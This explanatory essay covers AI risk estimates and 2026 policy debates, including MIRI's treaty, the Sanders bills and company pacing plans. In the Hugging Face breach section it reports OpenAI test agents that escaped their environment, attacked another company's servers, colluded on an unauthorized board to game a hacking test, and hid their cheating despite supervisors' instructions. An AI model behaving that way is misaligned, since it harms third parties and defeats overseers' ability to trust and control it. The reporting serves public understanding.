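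A person who puts the risk at 66% could still reject either proposal. They might expect superintelligence to take thirty years and prefer to negotiate once countries trust each other more. Or they might want governments to fund a different training method that they think would produce safer AI, a possibility that Barrett and colleagues say the book's framing leaves out. A person who puts the risk at 10% but thinks a treaty is urgent and would work could have more reason to sign.

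The draft agreement supplies some of the missing argument. Barrett and colleagues noted that a country that declines to sign can always sign later. Scher and colleagues answered that signing later may be too late, because chips spread, training gets cheaper and governments may build secret data centers. They also feared that AI might begin to automate its own development. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as the training of new ones, which is much harder. These reasons to act early depend on how fast verification gets harder, which a survey of p(doom) can't measure.

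They were less convincing on whether a long halt is the best remedy. They conceded that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They rejected plans to have AI systems do the safety research, partly because they considered it irresponsible to gamble on success. But a treaty is also a gamble because, as they admitted, it was hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work.

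### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered the most developed alternative in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They called AI "normal" because they considered it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can have serious consequences.

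A slow spread affects the risk by giving people time to learn. A company will usually try a system on something minor before putting it in charge of something important, and will see it fail there if it is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people could control an AI without perfecting its goals, by limiting its access, monitoring it, and building in automatic shutoffs, as engineers do with other systems they don't fully trust.

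They proposed building resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, an AI model can't reliably distinguish a request for a fraudulent email from a request for an honest one, since the text may be identical, so it makes more sense to improve the filters that protect the recipient. Similarly, governments could strengthen computer security and public health, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. Several of these measures are also on the MIRI researchers' list of first steps.

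Narayanan and Kapoor thought that restricting who can build powerful AI could make the world more dangerous. If a few approved companies supplied every hospital, bank and power grid, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. Those companies would also hold enormous power, and fewer outside researchers could examine their models. Since training keeps getting cheaper, the restrictions would probably fail eventually, and by then society would have had little practice at defending itself. They concluded that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, so a government can't play it safe by adopting a little of each program.

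Scher and colleagues accepted that defenses were worth building but thought they would not be enough. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and biological weapons may be among them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have better tools for a few dangerous years.

The argument about slow adoption also does not apply to AI companies themselves, which can use their own models as soon as they are ready, even if a hospital may take ten years to trust a new system. In September 2025, Amodei said Claude was already writing the vast majority of the code used to support Claude and design its successor, according to Windows Central. If AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, cautious customers elsewhere will not slow it down.

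The two programs are therefore partly responses to different dangers, which a single p(doom) adds together. Suppose the total risk is 20%, and a catastrophe again does 100 units of harm. Resilience has drawbacks equal to 0.5 units of harm and removes half the risk from human misuse, but only a tenth of the risk from AI that escapes control. A treaty has drawbacks equal to 6 units, including the danger that governments abuse it, and removes half of each risk.

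If misuse accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points of risk, resilience has a net value of 7.9 units and the treaty 4. If loss of control accounts for 16 points, the value of resilience falls to 3.1 while the treaty's stays at 4, making the treaty the better choice. Two people who both estimate the risk at 20% could therefore favor opposite programs. A government might want both programs, unless Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions weaken a society's defenses.

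## 2026: risk estimates in American bills and the election campaign

MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025 that no government was ready to sign. Four months later, a p(doom) estimate appeared in a bill before the US Senate. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25 to halt construction of AI data centers. His reasons included Geoffrey Hinton's belief that there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping people out.

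### A probability among the findings

Many American bills open with findings, which explain why Congress should act but impose no duties. The findings in Sanders's bill are the clearest documentary link between the 2023 proposals and American legislation. He quotes the pause letter's demand for a pause of at least six months, and the 2023 text in which Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founders called for the leading developers of superintelligence to coordinate. He also quotes the 2025 Statement's call for a prohibition.

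Sanders used his sources selectively. In the same 2023 text, Altman and his co-founders had rejected a complete stop. Sanders also lists Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as supporters of slowing down, although both had said they would support it if others slowed down too. His bill would stop American construction without waiting for anyone else.

Hinton's figure is the only probability of catastrophe in the bill's findings. Sanders doesn't give a time frame for it or Hinton's reasons, and he doesn't mention lower estimates, such as the 5% median among AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to legislators justifying expensive restrictions with a number that reflects an expert's personal judgment. Their objection would be more damaging if the bill relied mainly on Hinton, but most of the bill is about other things.

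Six of the ten prominent people in the first half of the findings are included for their predictions or plans about jobs. For example, Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Sanders's public case had a similar emphasis. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented the moratorium, during an energy crisis, as a way to allow time for strong federal rules.

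The moratorium would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts (about as much as 16,000 American homes use) and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers but could not upgrade those centers.

Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The government would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

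Proof that AI would never kill anyone would therefore not be enough to restart construction. But Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time by passing another law, even if none of the conditions had been met. During the moratorium, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The reports would not have to cover the models that companies train there.

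These additional aims lower the risk estimate at which someone should support the bill. Suppose again that a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and that the moratorium does 3 units of harm and removes 5% of the risk. Someone who counts no other benefit should support it if they put the risk above 60%. If they also expect 2.5 units of benefit from lower electricity bills and better jobs, the threshold falls to 10%. Someone who expects more than 3 units of such benefits should support it even if they put the risk at zero.

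It is unclear how much the moratorium would slow AI. A writer for the magazine Asterisk argued that blocking construction would make little difference. A reader replied that Sanders's bill was the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering, because it would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, so American companies could not simply build abroad. This argument depends on China needing several more years to match the best American AI chips, which the reader said experts expected.

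The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In late May, Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still showed no progress after the day the bill was introduced.

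### The Hugging Face breach

In March, Sanders had relied on what prominent people predicted. By September he could point to something that had happened.

On July 9, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). At a security conference in August, two OpenAI employees traced the breach's origins to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model.

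METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days; people had at first believed that only one or two took part (the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

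In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, skeptics said that demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways would be among the things most likely to change their minds. The breach was a partial demonstration, because the agents got out of their test environment, cooperated on a scale nobody had planned and concealed it, much as people worried about losing control of AI had feared. But they were apparently trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power, and the damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

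How much the breach should change someone's p(doom) depends on what they expected. A person at 50% who had long predicted such failures has learned little from it, and less than a person at 0.1% who thought them very unlikely. The breach also gives a reason to regulate that doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom), because a company broke into another company's computers without meaning to and didn't announce it for twelve days.

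### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his second bill on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

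This time Sanders and Casar cited incidents and company promises, not a probability. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the Hugging Face breach and mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It also quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

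Sanders and Casar could therefore present a pause as something the companies had already accepted in principle. But under such promises, each company decides for itself whether it has reached the point where it must stop. A company that kept going could say its safeguards were still adequate, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Sanders and Casar at first published only a summary of their bill. The full text followed on September 23, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department.

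Companies would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

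The computing threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill is a tenth of California's and about half of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. The bill would therefore have stopped GPT-4, the most powerful model the pause letter would have allowed. It would not have stopped DeepSeek's V3, which came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a third of the threshold. If training keeps requiring less computing, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

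Unusually, the end of the pause depends on hiring and rule-making rather than on a date or a scientific consensus. A president who favored the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked it could end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and would let it use export controls to slow other countries' progress. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union despite his hostility to communism. Reagan's treaty is a good precedent for negotiating with a rival but a weaker one for the bill, which would stop American companies first, because the treaty bound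 both countries at once.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed it anyway. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, who thought the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. That implies a very high risk estimate, conditional on staying on that path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expected superintelligence to go either extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". He did not say how likely he thought the bad outcome was, though the probability may not matter much to someone who considers the gamble itself unacceptable.

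Not everyone who feared superintelligence supported the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the government would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely (Common Dreams). That bill would be worth having at almost any risk estimate, but voluntary guidelines would probably not satisfy Scholz.

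The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had no bill number yet when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Could the ban cover existing models?

A system counts as superintelligence under the bill if it meets either of two criteria. The wording of the definition seems to have changed between the announcement and the bill.

| Part of the definition | Summary of September 3 | Bill of September 23, as Stan paraphrases it |
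|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Danger | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

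The first wording of the ban might well have covered models that were already on sale. By September 2026 the best models could match skilled people at programming, mathematics, translation and much else, which is arguably a broad range. If Brockman was right that Astra might count as AGI, it was at least close to the threshold.

The later wording is harder to meet, because a system has to beat people, not just equal them, in most areas. But it doesn't specify which people. A model could outperform the average adult at most written work and still do worse than the best specialist in each field. The result also depends on how the tasks are divided. Counting every branch of mathematics separately will give a different answer from counting mathematics as one task alongside cooking, negotiating and raising children.

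Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a company could keep a model just below the threshold and let customers push it over with a little extra training. The phrase means a developer has to know what other people could make of its model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier bill, has almost the same phrase, but it counts a system as superintelligence only if the system has, or could easily acquire, all the characteristics on a list. Under Sanders and Casar's definition, meeting either half is enough.

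The part about danger would bring the dispute over p(doom) into the law. Inspectors can't test directly whether a model could disempower humanity, so they would have to judge from indirect evidence. An official who thinks such a catastrophe is nearly impossible would clear almost any model, while one who thinks it likely might clear none of the strongest. They could therefore disagree about whether a developer had committed a crime even if they agreed about every test result.

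Another provision is the one most likely to affect existing models. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign that the department would monitor. If these characteristics are grounds for a ban, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably be banned, since they hid their cheating. OpenAI also said in 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

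Casar was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI systems. This is consistent with the bill's computing threshold, which exempts most AI systems, but it leaves unclear what would happen to the few dozen large models that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### Coxon's warning and the response in Congress

The bill may have drawn notice because people inside the industry began saying similar things. On September 8, five days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon posted on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He had left his research job at Anthropic after four months to say so, giving up his equity in the company (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

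Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks thought that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Like the open letters of 2023, these statements contain no probabilities and are compatible with both low and high estimates. Coxon's deadline is more informative, because a 5% chance of extinction by 2030 would be far more alarming than a 5% chance by 2100. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) soon reported the deadline less precisely, as "within a decade", which more than doubles the time available.

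The posts nevertheless quickly prompted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, to call for urgent action. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to give people a "kill switch" for any AI system. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, warned against haste and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

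In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Korea Daily, which attributes this to Reuters, adds that the Republican Josh Hawley had demanded details of the Hugging Face breach.

One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who brought "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported creating a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees' staff would not have to spend time learning about the subject.

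The remark about credibility suggests a possible bias in published estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected that loyalty to the AI safety movement raised some people's estimates, but an expert who wants to be useful to a skeptical committee has a reason to give a lower estimate or none at all.

The Republican leaders of the House did very little. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. The House had only four working days left before the election, so many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, if they won. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI would be much easier than fixing the national debt and called it "so straightforward", since even the industry wanted regulation. That was optimistic, because the members who wanted to act supported measures ranging from a kill switch to a permanent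 ban.

### Trump's attack

Amodei publicly called for a slowdown the following weekend, and President Trump responded in three social media posts on September 14. He alleged "a sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, who already had great regulatory and criminal powers over the companies (Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

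Eight days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call.

Trump evidently agreed with Sanders that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but he expected the country that built it to control it. Someone confident of that has a strong reason to race. If the builder is likely to lose control, however, building it first brings no advantage, as in Grace's model when the chance of doom is high. Trump gave no estimate of that chance. Sanders told the Associated Press that he thought the president understood little about the issue and cared mainly about how a slowdown would affect the economy.

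The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had also dismissed the warnings from Anthropic's staff as fear of data centers and change, put into well-crafted tweets. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk.

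### Likelihood, sincerity and cost

Trump used the word "conspiracy" for both people who feared extinction and people who didn't want a data center near their homes. Sanders had also grouped them together, for the opposite purpose, by including Hinton's estimate and electricity bills in the same legislation. This helped him find allies such as Steve Bannon, who agrees with him about very little else but also opposes the data centers. Grouping them also made it hard to tell what people disagreed about, because they were arguing at once about how large the danger was, whether the people warning of it were honest, and how much acting would cost.

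P(doom) is supposed to measure the size of the danger. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, Scholz's "most likely outcome" and the anonymous lawmaker's view that Coxon was wrong are all claims about that. METR's findings about the breach are relevant to it, but a chief executive's motives and the price of electricity are not.

Coxon's post was mostly about honesty. It argued that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, and did not try to show that it would. He is a good witness to their beliefs, since he had worked with some of them and gave up money to speak. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account of those beliefs while still working at an AI company. The employees who endorsed Sanders's bill supported a measure that could end their employers' most important work, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that talk of doom is advertising. Chief executives' motives are less clear,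 because they may benefit from a reputation for both power and responsibility.

None of this shows that the belief is true. A company that worries about extinction may attract employees who already worry about it, and a person can't find out whether they are right by spending four months there. If Amodei were only pretending to believe it, Hinton's reasons for his own estimate would be no stronger or weaker.

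People who agree about the danger can still disagree about who should pay to reduce it. Under the March bill, the costs would fall on technology companies, their customers and people who would have built the data centers. Trump compared the industry to a golden goose that the country should not kill. Casar complained that companies decide how much risk to take on everybody else's behalf, which he said was "not how this works in any other industry". His complaint could be valid even if the risk were small. Someone could also put the risk at 20% and oppose the September bill because Americans would bear the burden of pausing while China carried on.

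### The midterm campaign

According to Edelson, fears about AI were becoming a major issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections by mid-September. Some of these fears were about the environment. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on it, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern is closer to the conditions in Sanders's March bill than to Hinton's estimate, and a candidate could campaign on it without believing that AI poses any risk of extinction.

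Possible 2028 presidential candidates also hurried to publish proposals. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar released their full bill. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Justifying this kind of oversight takes a much lower risk estimate than justifying a ban.

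Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI, and Lieu privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. When Solender reported this on September 11, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue the idea if his party won a majority. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Any new bill would then need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

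## 2026: the rival plans for slowing AI development

While Congress argued about whether to restrict AI at all, the companies building it published plans for slowing down. In 2023 no major laboratory agreed to pause for six months. By December 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits on the pace of development, and each had briefly held up some of its own training. They disagreed about what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last and who should enforce it.

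### Waiting for the others

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's models could not yet do this, but by May they were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

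Favaro and Clark thought a slowdown would probably be good for the world if it worked. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in front. Its pause would therefore depend on what competitors do, however dangerous AI becomes in the meantime, and until they agree, every company can keep training whatever it likes. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not propose answers.

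The plans treated verification as much harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A satellite can find a large data center, as Max Tegmark pointed out in 2023, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. For this reason, MIRI's 2025 draft agreement relied on inspectors inside the buildings.

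On July 28, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed.

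The employees wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They named no trigger or duration, and their request would not have restricted any company. The request makes sense even for someone with a fairly low p(doom), just as someone who doesn't expect a fire may still pay for a fire escape. Someone who is sure that a slowdown would always do harm has less reason to want the tools, since governments might use them.

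OpenAI backed the letter as a company. It said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). It had been just as vague about timing before the 2023 pause letter. Altman, a little more urgently, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

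### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

Dario Amodei had argued in January that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow down. In September he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with no worse aims but greater capabilities, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

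Like the case for SB 1047, this part of Amodei's argument does not depend on p(doom).

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
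3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm it. Amodei did not set a fixed duration, but he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

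Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar objection in 2023. By 2026, Amodei thought, the models had become an "almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers.

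A person could therefore change their mind about a slowdown without raising their p(doom). In this example, a catastrophe again counts as 100 units of harm, and a delay forgoes 2 units of benefits. If researchers in 2023 could have used the delay to remove only 2% of the risk, it would not have been worthwhile at any p(doom). If they can now remove 20%, it is worthwhile at any p(doom) above 10%. On these invented figures, someone who put the risk at 25% throughout should have opposed the delay in 2023 and supported it in 2026.

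### Risk as a choice

On November 30, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. Stuart Russell had made much the same point at Schumer's forum in 2023, when he called the threat "a decision problem".

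If this is right, risk estimates are still useful, but they need conditions attached. For example, if the risk were 5% when every leading developer is careful and 30% otherwise, and there were a one-in-five chance that all of them would be careful, the overall risk would be 25%. Amodei gave that figure in 2025, although he has not broken it down this way. A law that raised the chance of everyone being careful to four in five would reduce the risk to 10%. Much of a person's p(doom) may therefore be a forecast about politics and competition.

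Yudkowsky could agree that the risk depends on people's choices and still want a ban, because he thinks current methods would probably kill everyone even in careful hands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince the company.

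### Amodei's proposed law and its speed limit

Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development, including the power to block risky training. Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

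He had described the testing part in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, outside experts would test any model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed (The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026)). Companies could still release models that passed or fell below the threshold.

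The newer proposal was a speed limit, which would require a company that trains a model advancing the frontier to wait before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 and might extend this later (BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). During the wait, a company could still use the model for other purposes.

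A 14-day wait hardly slows anyone as long as a new generation takes months to build, especially since researchers can keep using the previous model. It would matter much more if progress suddenly accelerated and AI began building its successors in days. If each generation builds only the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast the AI works, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

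Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For now, Anthropic alone decides when either delay ends.

### OpenAI's limits and the search for a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Below the current limit, companies could continue as before.

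In 2023 Altman and Brockman argued against stopping the development of superintelligence. By 2026 they would rather never build it than give up human control over the future. But their new proposal was less specific about enforcement than their earlier one, which called for an international agency with inspectors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

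In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent can refuse to raise a limit.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the predictions are as uncertain as a coin toss.

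Pachocki expected models to gain further transformative abilities, though he didn't know which ones, once the logarithm of their perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. He wanted companies to stop at a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning.

Unlike the computing thresholds in California's law and the Sanders bill, a perplexity limit remains effective as training methods become more efficient, because perplexity measures what the training achieved rather than how much computing it used.

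However, the scores are hard to compare across companies. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models have the same total prediction error of 910 on a passage, measured in logarithms. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, they score 0.70 and 0.50 per token, which makes the second model wrongly look much better. Companies could avoid this problem by testing models on the same text and dividing the error by the number of characters.

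In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised objections to perplexity that a common unit would not solve. He published the company's scores on December 4 and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which they learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. He also thought companies could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

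Pachocki had suggested combining perplexity with "other measurements", which partly answers Kaplan, but the companies would have to agree on those too. Anthropic had proposed three in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first comes closest to measuring the danger that Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent. However, a limit on automated research could allow a powerful model that does no AI research, which a perplexity limit could stop.

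### The Security Council in September 2026

Altman and Amodei had already taken their case to the UN Security Council on September 23, where Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. Altman asked for international AI standards, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about incidents. Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and that the problem was bigger than any one company. Both men said their companies would slow down when necessary, although both companies had released new models in the week or so since the two first called for pacing (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

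Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council about AI that acts independently of human control, and said no country could contain the danger alone. Britain supported the call for cooperation, and China wanted shared global governance. The United States refused to accept a pause or new global governance (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). At the Council's 2023 meeting, the American delegate had not mentioned a new agency, but now the US government was rejecting international rules that American companies were asking for.

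Altman's requests for incident reports and secure channels were modest and would not prevent anyone from training a model. The American refusal did not rule out all such measures. Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, one of the first measures MIRI's researchers had suggested in 2025. A White House accord on superintelligence had also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

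### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but did not want him to set the pace of AI development. Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning the race, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

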